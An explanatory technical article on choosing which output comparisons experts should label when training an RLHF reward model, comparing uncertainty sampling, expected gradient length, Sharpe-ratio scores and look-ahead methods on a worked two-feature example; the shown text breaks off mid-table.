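# Choosing outputs for expert labels by their expected effect on a reward model

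## What is being chosen, and what should a good choice achieve?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single numerical score meant to predict how people would judge the output. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of adjusting a language model to human preferences. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for human judges, who could not read every answer.

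People still have to supply the judgements that a reward model learns from, and in specialist fields those people are expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the example of marking genes and diseases in biomedical text, which often takes a biologist with a PhD. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, also note that human preference labels are costly in expert domains. A language model can write many answers in the time an expert takes to read one, so someone has to choose which outputs the experts see. Researchers in active learning study such choices, hoping that well-chosen labels will improve a model more than random ones. In a toy problem from Settles, a classifier reaches 90% accuracy with thirty chosen labels and 70% with thirty random ones.

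### How comparisons train a reward model

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which an expert sees a prompt with two outputs and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from a public dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One output is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person preferred the second output, and that choice is the label. It is all the reward model receives from the person's reading.

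Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write d for the margin, the reward model's score for the first output minus its score for the second. The probability that the expert prefers the first output is then

p = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives p = 0.5, a margin of 1.5 gives 0.818, and a margin of −1.5 gives 0.182. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. As Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability where it was.

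Training then needs a measure of how badly the reward model predicted each label. This is the loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred output − score of the rejected output).

With a margin of 1.5, the loss is 0.20 if the expert picks the first output, as the model predicted, and 1.70 if the expert picks the second. Training changes the reward model to lower the average loss over all the labelled comparisons.

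Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores. To do this, it uses a gradient, which is a list of the rates at which some quantity rises as each parameter increases. Training computes the gradient of the loss and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The selection scores in this field also rely heavily on the gradient of the margin d, written g and called the gradient difference. It describes how much d would change if each parameter changed slightly.

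g has a simple form when only the weights in the reward model's final layer count as parameters. Lambert describes the usual design, in which a pretrained language model converts the prompt and output into a list of numbers, called features, and a small linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In this case, g is the first output's features minus the second output's features, and the margin is the sum of each weight times the corresponding entry of g. Fitting the weights then amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, on feature differences.

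A language model of moderate size supplies about 4,000 features, but two are enough to show how selection works. Suppose feature 1 measures an output's formatting, feature 2 measures its factual support, and the trained weights are (0.25, 0.75). One point of factual support then raises the score as much as three points of formatting.

### The selection loop

Selection runs in rounds. The developer starts with a small set of labelled comparisons, trains a first reward model, and gathers a candidate pool, a collection of comparisons that no expert has judged. The developer then uses a formula to give each candidate an acquisition score and ranks the candidates by that score. Experts judge the top-ranked batch. The developer adds their answers to the earlier labels, retrains the reward model, and recomputes the acquisition scores, because the retrained model gives different margins. The rounds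 end when the budget runs out or the reward model is good enough.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) ran a version of this loop in *Reviving The Classics*, starting each round with 500 prompts and ten outputs per prompt. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, so each round had 22,500 possible comparisons between outputs for the same prompt. They randomly selected 20,000 of these as candidates and had between 125 and 1,000 labelled, at most one in twenty. An existing reward model provided the labels in place of human annotators.

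In a different setup, Melikidze and colleagues had thirty language models answer every prompt, and the selection rule picked one of the 435 possible pairs of answers for each prompt. A language model simulated the annotator. Because every prompt gets a label, selection can improve the pair the annotator sees but cannot avoid using a label on an uninformative prompt. Liu and colleagues also cover methods that choose the annotator along with the comparison, which makes sense when some experts are more reliable than others.

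If experts labelled one comparison at a time, every choice could take all the earlier answers into account. In practice, developers send experts a batch. Ten candidates with excellent scores may be near copies of each other, in which case the first answer makes the other nine redundant. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) therefore treats diversity within the batch as a separate requirement.

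Several acquisition rules cost almost nothing to compute, and any elaborate score has to justify itself against them:

- Random choice gives every candidate the same chance.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the comparisons whose predicted probability is closest to one half.
- The largest-margin rule takes the comparisons with the widest predicted gap between the two outputs. Shen and colleagues credit it to Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, who combined a measure of the preference model's certainty with the entropy, or spread, of the language model's own predictions.
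- Diversity rules leave the predicted preference aside and spread the labels over the feature space, for instance by collecting feature differences that point in many directions.

Uncertainty sampling and the largest-margin rule rank the candidates in opposite orders, and each has a respectable argument behind it. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player's strength. Melikidze and colleagues in effect argue that a label is clean when the answers differ widely in quality and ambiguous when they are similarly strong.

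A probability of one half is also hard to interpret. Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, distinguish uncertainty due to lack of data, which more labels can reduce, from uncertainty due to randomness in the answers, which they cannot. A reward model may give p = 0.5 because its training data included nothing like these outputs or because experts split evenly over them, and uncertainty sampling ranks both cases at the top.

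None of these rules computes how the expert's answer would change the reward model. The scores discussed from here on do, and the kind of change they measure matters a good deal.

### Parameters, predictions and errors

Developers pay for expert labels to reduce the reward model's errors, which are the cases where it ranks two outputs differently from the experts, among the outputs it will have to score in use. A label can change the model's parameters, and through them both the probabilities it gives to other comparisons (its predictions) and its errors. Changes in the parameters are much easier to calculate, and expected gradient length, the simplest score in this family, measures only these changes.

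The two-feature model shows how much these can differ. Suppose a batch of labels moves the weights from (0.25, 0.75) to (0.25, 1.25), a large change in the second weight, which applies to factual support. The prediction for two outputs with equal factual support doesn't change, because the second weight doesn't affect their margin. If two outputs match in formatting but differ by one point of factual support, the probability that the better-supported output wins rises from 0.68 to 0.78, but the ranking stays the same because the model already favored that output. If the first output instead leads by four points on formatting and trails by one on factual support, its margin goes from 0.25 to −0.25 and the ranking flips. This flip corrects an error if experts prefer the better-supported output, but introduces one if they prefer the better-formatted output.

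The same change to the reward model's parameters can be invisible, harmless, useful or damaging, depending on which outputs one looks at and how experts judge them. A score that measures only the size of the change can't distinguish these cases.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) give a more extreme example in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, where a well-known rule fails. The rule picks the label expected to yield the most information about the model's parameters. In their example, the model is a flexible curve, and the user wants to predict its height between 0 and 1, but the learner measures it at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the measurements become more numerous, farther apart and farther from that interval. The information they give about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information about its height between 0 and 1 shrinks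 to zero.

A large pool of unlabelled data creates much the same problem, even if few people would deliberately measure so far from where they want to predict. In a classification experiment by the same researchers, the parameter-information rule gave worse accuracy as they enlarged the pool. A bigger pool contains more unusual items, which are informative about parameters because nothing else resembles them. Settles similarly observes that in uncertainty sampling, the most uncertain item may be far from all the others, so labelling it does little to improve accuracy on the rest.

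How closely parameters and predictions are connected depends on the model. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the connection is tight in linear models, so learning about the parameters usually improves predictions on all inputs. Deep neural networks can have many redundant parameters, and some changes to them hardly alter the network's predictions. Reward models fall in between if one treats only the linear last layer as uncertain and keeps the features fixed. Even then, learning about the parameters doesn't guarantee better predictions, as the pair with equal factual support showed.

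Their remedy is to specify a target distribution, which describes the inputs where predictions will matter, and to value each label by what it contributes to predictions on those inputs. The target inputs don't need labels. For example, a hospital could use patient questions as the target even if it isn't allowed to show them to outside annotators, and buy labels only for questions it is free to share.

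Even with a fixed set of target outputs, a reward model's error can be measured in different ways. Shen and colleagues used test prompts with 500 outputs each, and measured both how well the reward model's ranking agreed with the simulated annotator's and how good the reward model's top-ranked output was. Swapping the 300th and 301st outputs lowers the agreement a little but doesn't change which one comes first. A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of many answers would want labels that make the top of the ranking more accurate, and may not care about the rest.

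### Three candidates

The acquisition scores also need a record of what earlier labels have established. That is the information matrix, H. It measures the curvature of the training loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Where the loss rises steeply, the labels rule out most other values. Where it is nearly flat, many values fit the labels about equally well. In the linear case, as Liu and colleagues set out, one comparison contributes

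p(1 − p) · ggᵀ,

where ggᵀ is a square table that holds the products of the entries of g with one another. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the prediction is even, and it falls toward zero as the prediction becomes certain. The expert's answer does not appear in the formula, so the developer can calculate the contribution before asking. Adding up the contributions of all past labels, plus a fixed amount for regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights), gives H.

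Suppose that past experts mostly compared outputs that differed in formatting, and that H = diag(40, 1), with 40 for the formatting weight, 1 for the factual-support weight and zeros off the diagonal. A comparison adds 0.25 to a feature's entry if the outputs differ by one point in that feature and the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The 40 is therefore equivalent to about 160 such comparisons and the 1 to four, counting the regularisation as if it were data. The inverse of H approximates the variance of the weights, which puts the formatting weight at 0.25 give or take 0.16, and the factual-support weight at 0.75 give or take 1. The second range includes zero, so the labels so far do not firmly establish even that experts like factual support.

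The developer can afford one more label and has three candidates.

| Candidate | g (formatting, factual support) | Margin d | Probability p | How the outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.2) | 0 | 0.5 | The first is slightly better formatted and slightly less well supported |
| B | (0, 2) | 1.5 | 0.818 | Same formatting; the first is clearly better supported |
| C | (8, 0) | 2 | 0.881 | Same support; the first is far better formatted |

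Uncertainty sampling picks A, whose probability is exactly one half, and the largest-margin rule picks C. A's prediction is even because an advantage of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on formatting cancels a deficit of 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 on factual support. The two outputs are close on both features, so a label would change the weights only slightly. Uncertainty sampling uses only p, so it ignores both this closeness and H, even though the developer has forty times as much information about one weight as about the other.

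## How does expected gradient length score a comparison?

Expected gradient length scores a comparison by the average length of the loss gradient over the labels the expert might give, weighting each label by the probability the reward model assigns to it. The longer the gradient for a label, the further training on that label moves the parameters. A comparison has only two possible labels, and the model already assigns a probability to each, so the developer can compute the score before asking the expert.

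### Origin

Settles, Craven and Ray, in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning*, proposed the score in 2007 for a problem some way from reward modelling. They had images cut into about thirty segments each. A label on a whole image recorded whether an object appeared anywhere in it, and the learner could also ask about a single segment. If o is the model's probability that a segment shows the object, the segment's score is

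o × (gradient length if the answer is yes) + (1 − o) × (gradient length if it is no).

The rule beat random choice but hardly differed from uncertainty sampling. After 100 questions per image task, it had raised the area under the ROC curve by an average of 0.095, compared with 0.092 for uncertainty sampling and 0.068 for random choice. This area measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. On a set of text tasks, the rule and uncertainty sampling both gained 0.055, while random choice gained 0.008.

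Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, adapted the score to text tagging, where a label is a whole sequence of tags. A sentence has too many possible sequences to enumerate, so they averaged over the fifteen most probable. They also introduced the shortcut of using only the new item's gradient. The exact score uses the gradient of the loss on all the data, old and new, but the gradient on the old data is close to zero when training has just converged. The approximation is looser if training stopped early.

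Settles and Craven ran fifteen selection rules on eight text collections, starting from five labelled sequences and adding up to 150. The area under the learning curve, out of a possible 150, averaged 90.0 for expected gradient length, 91.6 for a simple form of uncertainty sampling and 83.1 for random choice. Expected gradient length also took eight to ten minutes to choose each query, and sometimes more than half an hour, while uncertainty sampling routinely took under a minute. They called the performance of expected gradient length mediocre and thought it probably wasn't worth the extra computation.

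Part of that cost came from computing gradients for many possible labels. For a comparison, one gradient is enough for both.

### The score for a comparison

If the first output wins, the loss is −log σ(d). Its rate of change with the margin d is −(1 − p), and the margin's own gradient is g, so the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)g. If the second output wins, the loss is −log σ(−d) and the gradient is pg. The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, since one label pushes the margin up and the other pushes it down. Their lengths are

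(1 − p)‖g‖ if the first output wins, and p‖g‖ if the second wins,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The label the model thought less likely always produces the longer gradient. Weighting each length by its probability gives

p · (1 − p)‖g‖ + (1 − p) · p‖g‖ = 2p(1 − p)‖g‖.

The two terms are equal. A surprising label moves the parameters further, but it is less likely in the same proportion.

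The score is therefore the uncertainty, 2p(1 − p), times the size of the gradient difference, ‖g‖. Settles and colleagues used 2p(1 − p) as the measure in their uncertainty sampling baseline. For a comparison, expected gradient length adds the factor ‖g‖.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) updates a reward model using the gradient of the predicted probability p rather than of the loss. That gradient is the same product, p(1 − p)g, and is close to zero for pairs the model is confident about. Expected gradient length is exactly twice the length of this gradient, so it can also be read as a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the parameters.

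Here are the scores for the three candidates, along with two variants that the following paragraphs explain.

| Candidate | p | ‖g‖ | Expected length, 2p(1 − p)‖g‖ | Expected squared length, p(1 − p)‖g‖² | Both labels equally likely, ‖g‖/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| B | 0.818 | 2 | 0.597 | 0.597 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.881 | 8 | 1.680 | 6.720 | 4.000 |

The rule picks C, the pair whose first output is far better formatted. C's uncertainty factor is less than half of A's, but its g is more than twelve times as long. C would score higher than B until C's margin passed about 3.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96.

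Expected gradient length doesn't just reverse the order given by uncertainty sampling. Suppose A's differences were ten times as large, so that g = (6, −2). The formatting advantage and the factual deficit would still cancel, p would still be 0.5, and uncertainty sampling would rate the new pair the same as A. Its expected gradient length would be 3.16, well ahead of C. Among pairs with even predictions, the score favors very different outputs over near copies, which is the main argument for using it.

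For pairs that differ in only one feature, the score rises and then falls as the difference grows. A larger difference increases both ‖g‖ and the margin, and eventually the model's confidence outweighs the longer gradient. In the linear model, if the feature's weight isn't zero, the score peaks at a margin of about 1.54, where p is 0.82, and B is almost exactly at that peak. Among such pairs, expected gradient length favors those where the model predicts a fairly clear preference, so the margins it favors are larger than those uncertainty sampling favors and smaller than those the largest-margin rule favors.

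Like uncertainty sampling, the score ignores H. C wins on formatting, the feature whose weight past labels have largely settled.

### Squared lengths and speech recognition

If one averages the squared lengths instead, the result is

p · (1 − p)²‖g‖² + (1 − p) · p²‖g‖² = p(1 − p)‖g‖².

This is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of p(1 − p)ggᵀ, the comparison's Fisher information, which is its contribution to the information matrix. Squaring gives more weight to large differences. C now scores eleven times as much as B, up from about three times, and for pairs that differ in one feature the score now peaks at a probability of 0.92.

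*Active Learning for Speech Recognition* (Huang, Child and colleagues, 2016) gives a statistical argument for the squared version. Until then, the usual justification was the intuition that a big change to the model must be informative. Huang and colleagues started from a standard result that, in large samples, the fitted parameters vary around their true values with a variance proportional to the inverse of the Fisher information in the training data. This causes variance in the loss on test items, by an amount that depends on the gradients at those items. Ideally, the selected data would minimise the variance in the loss, averaged over the test set. That is hard to optimise, so they instead maximised the trace of the Fisher information in the selected data, which means choosing the items with the largest expected squared gradient length.

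The last step is weak because the trace adds up information over all directions. A selection can raise it by adding information in a direction that past labels have already settled, which does little to reduce the variance in other directions. C would add 6.72 to an entry of H that is already 40, while B would add 0.60 to an entry that is 1. C therefore scores much higher on the trace, although B would remove a much larger share of the uncertainty about its weight.

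Still, the score had one of its better results in the speech experiment. Huang and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 190 hours of transcribed audio, about 100,000 clips, and then used each rule to choose clips from 1,700 untranscribed hours. A clip has too many possible transcripts to average over them all, so they averaged over the 100 most probable. With 20% of the pool transcribed, the character error rate on 156 hours of test audio was 9.59% for the gradient score, about 10.2% for two rules based on the model's confidence, and 10.84% for random choice. The word error rate was 11% lower, in relative terms, with the gradient score than with random choice.

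Huang and colleagues estimate that the score can save about half the transcription, because its result with 20% of the pool was close to that of random choice with 40%. This slightly overstates the saving on character errors, where random choice with 40% did a little better, at 9.28%. With 40% of the pool, the score's lead over the confidence rules had shrunk to almost nothing, at 8.67% against 8.68% for the better rule. Each rule was used to select all its examples in one batch, so the experiment doesn't cover repeated rounds.

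The score's ranking of the clips had almost no correlation with a ranking by uncertainty. The two rankings can also differ under the formula for comparisons, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, while ‖g‖ has no fixed upper limit.

### If the model's probability is wrong

The expectation relies on the reward model's own p, which may rest on very few labels. Suppose the true probability that an expert prefers the first output is π. The average gradient length is then

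[π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p]‖g‖.

For C, the model gives p = 0.881, which makes the expected gradient length 1.68. If nine experts in ten actually preferred the plainly formatted output, the average length would be 6.44. Labels on confident mistakes move the parameters most, but the ordinary score undervalues them because it weights the possible labels by the model's own probabilities.

One response is to treat both labels as equally likely. Setting π to one half gives

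½(1 − p)‖g‖ + ½p‖g‖ = ‖g‖/2,

whatever the value of p. Uncertainty plays no part in this version, and the rule picks the pairs with the longest gradient differences. It no longer marks down the model's confident mistakes, but it no longer marks down its confident correct predictions either, and those may be far more common. In the example it widens C's lead over B from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 4.

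### Grading one output

Experts sometimes grade outputs one at a time. If the grade is right or wrong, and the model's score s for the output gives a probability q = σ(s) that it is right, the same derivation yields

2q(1 − q)‖∇s‖,

where ∇s is the gradient of the score itself. This is the two-label formula from 2007 with a different training loss. Settles and colleagues trained on squared error, which multiplies each gradient by a further o(1 − o) for a single segment and so penalises confident predictions more heavily.

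If the expert grades on a scale and the model predicts a grade s, squared-error training gives a gradient whose length is proportional to |y − s| · ‖∇s‖ when the actual grade is y. An output's score is then proportional to the expected size of the prediction error times ‖∇s‖. If the developer assumes that grades scatter equally widely around every prediction, the expected error is the same for every candidate, and the rule picks the output with the largest ‖∇s‖. For the rule to account for differences in uncertainty, the model has to estimate how widely the grades will scatter for each output.

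Grading outputs one at a time also keeps shared features that a comparison would cancel. Suppose B's two outputs have features (9, 3) and (9, 1). In the comparison, the shared formatting value of 9 cancels, leaving g = (0, 2) with a length of 2. If the expert grades the first output alone, its gradient ∇s is (9, 3) with a length of 9.5, mostly from formatting. An output can then score high on gradient length because it has a lot of a feature that every candidate has.

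### The Sharpe-ratio version

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, start from the same pair of possible gradients but combine them differently. They were concerned that a high average could come from one unlikely label with a huge gradient, for instance if one of the outputs is gibberish. They borrowed the Sharpe ratio from finance, where it divides an investment's expected return by the standard deviation of the return. Here the gradient length takes the place of the return:

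score = expected gradient length / standard deviation of gradient length.

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons and treats it as an implicit reward model instead of training a separate one. An output's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss has the same form as before, with d now the difference between two implicit rewards, so the two gradient lengths are again (1 − p)‖g‖ and p‖g‖.

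The method has two versions. SHARP treats both labels as equally likely. The mean length is then ‖g‖/2, and the standard deviation is half the gap between the two lengths, |2p − 1| · ‖g‖/2. Dividing one by the other gives

SHARP = 1/|2p − 1| = coth(|d|/2).

W-SHARP weights the labels by the model's own probabilities. The mean is 2p(1 − p)‖g‖. The variance is the mean square minus the squared mean:

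p(1 − p)‖g‖² − 4p²(1 − p)²‖g‖² = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)²‖g‖².

Taking the square root and dividing gives

W-SHARP = 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1| = 1/sinh(|d|/2).

Coth and sinh are the hyperbolic cotangent and hyperbolic sine. The only property needed here is that coth(|d|/2) and 1/sinh(|d|/2) both fall steadily as |d| grows.

‖g‖ cancels in both versions. Belakaria and colleagues present this as a computational advantage, since the scores need no backpropagation, the computationally demanding step that computes gradients. But the cancellation also removes the only difference between expected gradient length and uncertainty sampling. Both scores depend only on |d| and are highest where |d| is smallest, so they rank pairs exactly as uncertainty sampling on the implicit reward margin does. SHARP is 1.57 for B and 1.31 for C, while W-SHARP is 1.22 for B and 0.85 for C. A has a margin of zero, which makes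 both scores infinite, so it ranks first in both versions even though its label would barely move the parameters.

Belakaria and colleagues trained three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B) on two public preference datasets, one about helpful and harmless answers and one drawn from Reddit. At each step they scored 384 pairs, took the labels for the top 64 and made one training update, up to a total of 28,672 labels. They then used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the datasets' preferred answers, showing it each pair in both orders.

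Both versions beat ordinary DPO, the only baseline, in all six combinations of model and dataset, by up to 5% in win rate. Ordinary DPO doesn't select pairs, so the experiments are best read as evidence that uncertainty sampling on the implicit margin beats training on unselected pairs. They can't show an advantage of the Sharpe ratio over uncertainty sampling, because the two would choose the same pairs.

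SHARP and W-SHARP performed about equally well. Belakaria and colleagues suggest this may be because good selection doesn't require knowing the model's probabilities. A simpler explanation, which follows from the algebra, is that the two versions select the same 64 pairs, apart from ties, when given the same model and the same 384 pairs to choose from. Any gap between their curves must therefore come from chance differences between runs.

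In DPO, the implicit margin between two outputs is zero when training has changed both of their probabilities by the same factor relative to the reference model. If the reference is the model from which training began, as it usually is, every margin is zero at the first step and all 384 pairs tie. Later, the rule picks the pairs whose relative probabilities training has changed least. That may be a sensible way to use labels, but it isn't the same as picking pairs whose two answers the language model would rate equally good.

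### Feature scale and output length

Expected gradient length depends on the units of the features. Suppose the developer records factual support in tenths of a point. Every value of that feature becomes ten times as large, and its weight falls from 0.75 to 0.075. All the margins and probabilities stay the same, so the reward model behaves the same for users. But B's g is now (0, 20), and its score rises from 0.597 to 5.97. C stays at 1.680, so the rule now picks B. Standardising the features, so that each varies by a similar amount across the pool, removes this dependence on units, but it assumes that a typical difference in one feature matters as much as a typical difference in another.

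In a large network, the developer's choice of which parameters to include has a similar effect, because each one contributes to ‖g‖. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2017 variant for text classification that used only the gradients of the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words.

An output's length can also affect the length of its gradient. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, and the logarithm of an output's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Its gradient is therefore a sum of token gradients. If these pointed in unrelated directions, an output with four times as many tokens would have a gradient about twice as long. If training averaged over tokens instead, the longer output's gradient would be about half as long as the shorter one's. The score can therefore favor long outputs or short ones,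 depending on whether the loss sums or averages over tokens.

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested a correction that scales all gradients to length one before computing the score. Their method ranks pairs by the length of the gradient difference, discounted in directions that earlier selections already cover, and has no factor for uncertainty. Compared with using raw gradients, scaling consistently improved the results for Gemma-2B, a small language model, on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. It made only a marginal difference on a dataset of Reddit summaries, which they attribute to the summaries being more uniform in length.

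Lin and colleagues give opposite accounts of the bias that scaling is supposed to remove. When describing the method, they cite earlier work which found that longer texts have smaller gradients, and conclude that the raw score would favor short answers. When discussing the experiment, they write that longer answers tend to have larger gradients and that the raw score favors those. The earlier work concerned data for instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, so the difference between summing and averaging over tokens might explain the conflict, which the paper doesn't address. The experiment supports scaling on one dataset but doesn't establish whether the raw score favors short or long answers.

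Older studies don't settle the direction either. In the speech experiment, the clips that scored high on gradient length but low on uncertainty were short and contained silence or filler words. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these were worthless outliers or cases the recogniser needed to learn.

Dividing a score by the length of the text is a common precaution against choosing long items, according to Zhang and colleagues. Settles and Craven tested this on several measures of uncertainty and disagreement, though not on gradient length. The divided scores did worse than the undivided ones in nearly all cases, often worse than random choice, and sometimes favored short sentences with nothing to tag. Always choosing the longest sequence did little better than random choice, averaging 83.9 against 83.1.

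Scaling gradients to length one also discards information, and how much depends on which gradients the developer scales. If the developer scales each output's gradient separately, outputs with features (1, 1) and (3, 3) get the same scaled gradient and their difference is zero, although the second has more of both features. If the developer scales g itself, ‖g‖ is 1 for every pair and expected gradient length reduces to 2p(1 − p). The three candidates then score 0.500, 0.298 and 0.210, and the rule picks A, as uncertainty sampling does.

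## How can a score count changed predictions or removed errors?

Look-ahead scores measure the effect of a label on the reward model's predictions, whereas expected gradient length measures a change in its parameters. The developer assumes the expert gave a particular answer, retrains the reward model with it, and checks what the new model predicts for other comparisons.

Of the two main look-ahead scores, expected error reduction measures how much error or uncertainty would remain on the other comparisons, while expected model output change measures how far the predictions would move.

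### The two formulas

Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning Through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, proposed expected error reduction for sorting documents into categories. For comparisons, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take a candidate and suppose that the expert prefers its first output.
2. Add that label to the training data and retrain the reward model.
3. Let the retrained model predict a set of held-out comparisons, and add up its expected error on them.
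4. Repeat with the opposite label.
5. Average the two totals, using the current model's p and 1 − p as weights.
6. Do this for every candidate, and show the expert the one with the lowest average.

The held-out comparisons have no labels, so the error in step 3 has to come from the model's own probabilities. Roy and McCallum mainly used entropy. If the model gives a held-out comparison the probability q, its entropy is

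S(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An even prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats and a certain one has zero. Write q for the current probability, q⁺ for the probability after retraining with the first output as winner, and q⁻ for the probability after retraining with the second. Then

expected error reduction = Σ [S(q) − p · S(q⁺) − (1 − p) · S(q⁻)],

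where the sum runs over the held-out comparisons.

This score uses the model's own beliefs twice, to weight the two possible labels and to estimate the error. Roy and McCallum acknowledged that it favors labels that reinforce what the model already believes, and argued that useful labels usually do agree with most of those beliefs. But a label that would make the model more confident in a wrong ranking still gets a good score. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) describes an optimistic variant by Guo and Greiner, which scores each candidate by the label that would reduce the estimated error most, instead of averaging over both labels.

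Freytag, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Selecting Influential Examples*, proposed expected model output change for recognising objects in images. With d, d⁺ and d⁻ as the margins that correspond to q, q⁺ and q⁻, it is

expected model output change = average of [p · |d⁺ − d| + (1 − p) · |d⁻ − d|]

over the held-out comparisons. In both formulas, the held-out set plays the part of the target distribution.

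### The three candidates after retraining

For the small linear model, one Newton step approximates retraining well. The step minimizes a quadratic approximation of the loss around the current weights. The new label first raises the information matrix from H to H′ = H + p(1 − p)ggᵀ. The weights then change by (1 − p)H′⁻¹g if the first output wins and by −pH′⁻¹g if the second wins.

B's outputs differ only in factual support, so only the weight on factual support changes. That weight's entry in the matrix rises from 1 to 1 + 0.149 × 4 = 1.597. If the expert picks the better-supported output, as the model predicts, the weight rises by 0.182 × 2 / 1.597 = 0.23. If the expert picks the other output, the weight falls by 0.818 × 2 / 1.597 = 1.02.

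The outputs in one held-out comparison differ by (0, 1), with equal formatting and a one-point difference in factual support. The margin is 0.75. The expected label would raise it to 0.98, while the surprising label would lower it to −0.27 and reverse the ranking. The expected absolute change in the margin is 0.818 × 0.23 + 0.182 × 1.02 = 0.37.

The entropy of the held-out prediction starts at 0.627 nats. The expected label lowers it to 0.586, and the surprising label raises it to 0.684 because it leaves the model close to undecided. The surprising label is much less likely, so the average weighted by probability is 0.604, a fall of 0.023.

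| Candidate | Held-out margin if the first output wins | Held-out margin if the second wins | Expected absolute change | Expected entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.6267 |
| B | 0.98 | −0.27 | 0.37 | 0.6042 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6275 |

Both scores pick B. C had the longest expected gradient, but its label would have no effect on this held-out comparison. If the held-out outputs differed by one point of formatting instead, C's label would still move the margin by only 0.036 on average, because the 40 in H keeps the formatting weight from changing much. C would score higher than B on output change only if the held-out outputs differed about ten times as much in formatting as in factual support.

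For a linear model and one Newton step, the expected change in a held-out margin is

2p(1 − p) · |hᵀH′⁻¹g|,

where h is the held-out comparison's gradient difference. The uncertainty factor is the same as in expected gradient length, but the length of g gives way to a term that depends on what past labels have settled and on whether the candidate and the held-out comparison have anything in common.

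### Noise, and changes for the worse

*Active Learning with Statistical Models* (Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1996) splits a learner's expected error into noise in the labels, systematic bias in the learner, and variance due to the particular training data. More labels can't remove the noise, so a comparison on which experts split evenly still has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

Comparisons like that add a large constant to every candidate's total. This would do no harm if the totals were exact, but they are estimates. *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) suggests that errors in the large terms may hide the small differences between candidates. Suppose the developer checks each candidate against a fresh random sample of 100 held-out comparisons, from a pool where half are toss-ups and half are nearly certain, each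 of the latter with an entropy of 0.1 nats. The total varies by about 3 nats from sample to sample by chance, while a gain as large as B's on all 100 comparisons would add up to only 2.3 nats.

Output change is less affected by this problem because it subtracts the old prediction from the new one for each comparison, so a toss-up that stays a toss-up contributes zero. Using the same held-out sample for every candidate gives expected error reduction much of the same protection. Randomness in retraining can still affect both scores, because it can change predictions that have nothing to do with the label.

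On the other hand, output change counts a change for the worse exactly like a change for the better. Freytag and colleagues justify it as an upper bound on the improvement. Imagine an ideal model trained on all possible data, and measure error as the distance from its predictions. The distance from the old model to the ideal one can't be longer than the route through the new model, so

old error − new error ≤ distance between the old and new predictions.

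A label that changes no predictions can't remove any errors, but one that changes many might remove errors or add them, and the bound doesn't distinguish between these cases. The bound also requires a loss that behaves like a distance, such as the absolute difference or the number of wrong rankings. The logarithmic loss used to train a reward model doesn't behave this way.

### Early results

In Roy and McCallum's first test, a simple word-counting classifier started with six labelled posts and had to separate newsgroup posts on computer graphics from posts on a windowing system. Expected error reduction needed 16 more labels to bring it to 77.2% accuracy, while a rule based on disagreement among a committee of three classifiers needed 68. Nearly all of the first ten posts chosen by expected error reduction were FAQs, tutorials or how-to guides, compared with about six of the committee rule's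 first ten. The saving was smaller on a harder pair of newsgroups, where expected error reduction needed a little over 40 labels and the committee rule about 70.

The score did much worse when Freytag and colleagues adapted it to Gaussian processes, which are models that give every prediction a normal distribution and can be updated without retraining from scratch. They made 100 two-class tasks from each of two image collections and ran each task from ten random starts. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve, in percent, after 50 labels.

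| Rule | ImageNet | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 76.8 | 81.7 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 77.0 | 84.3 |
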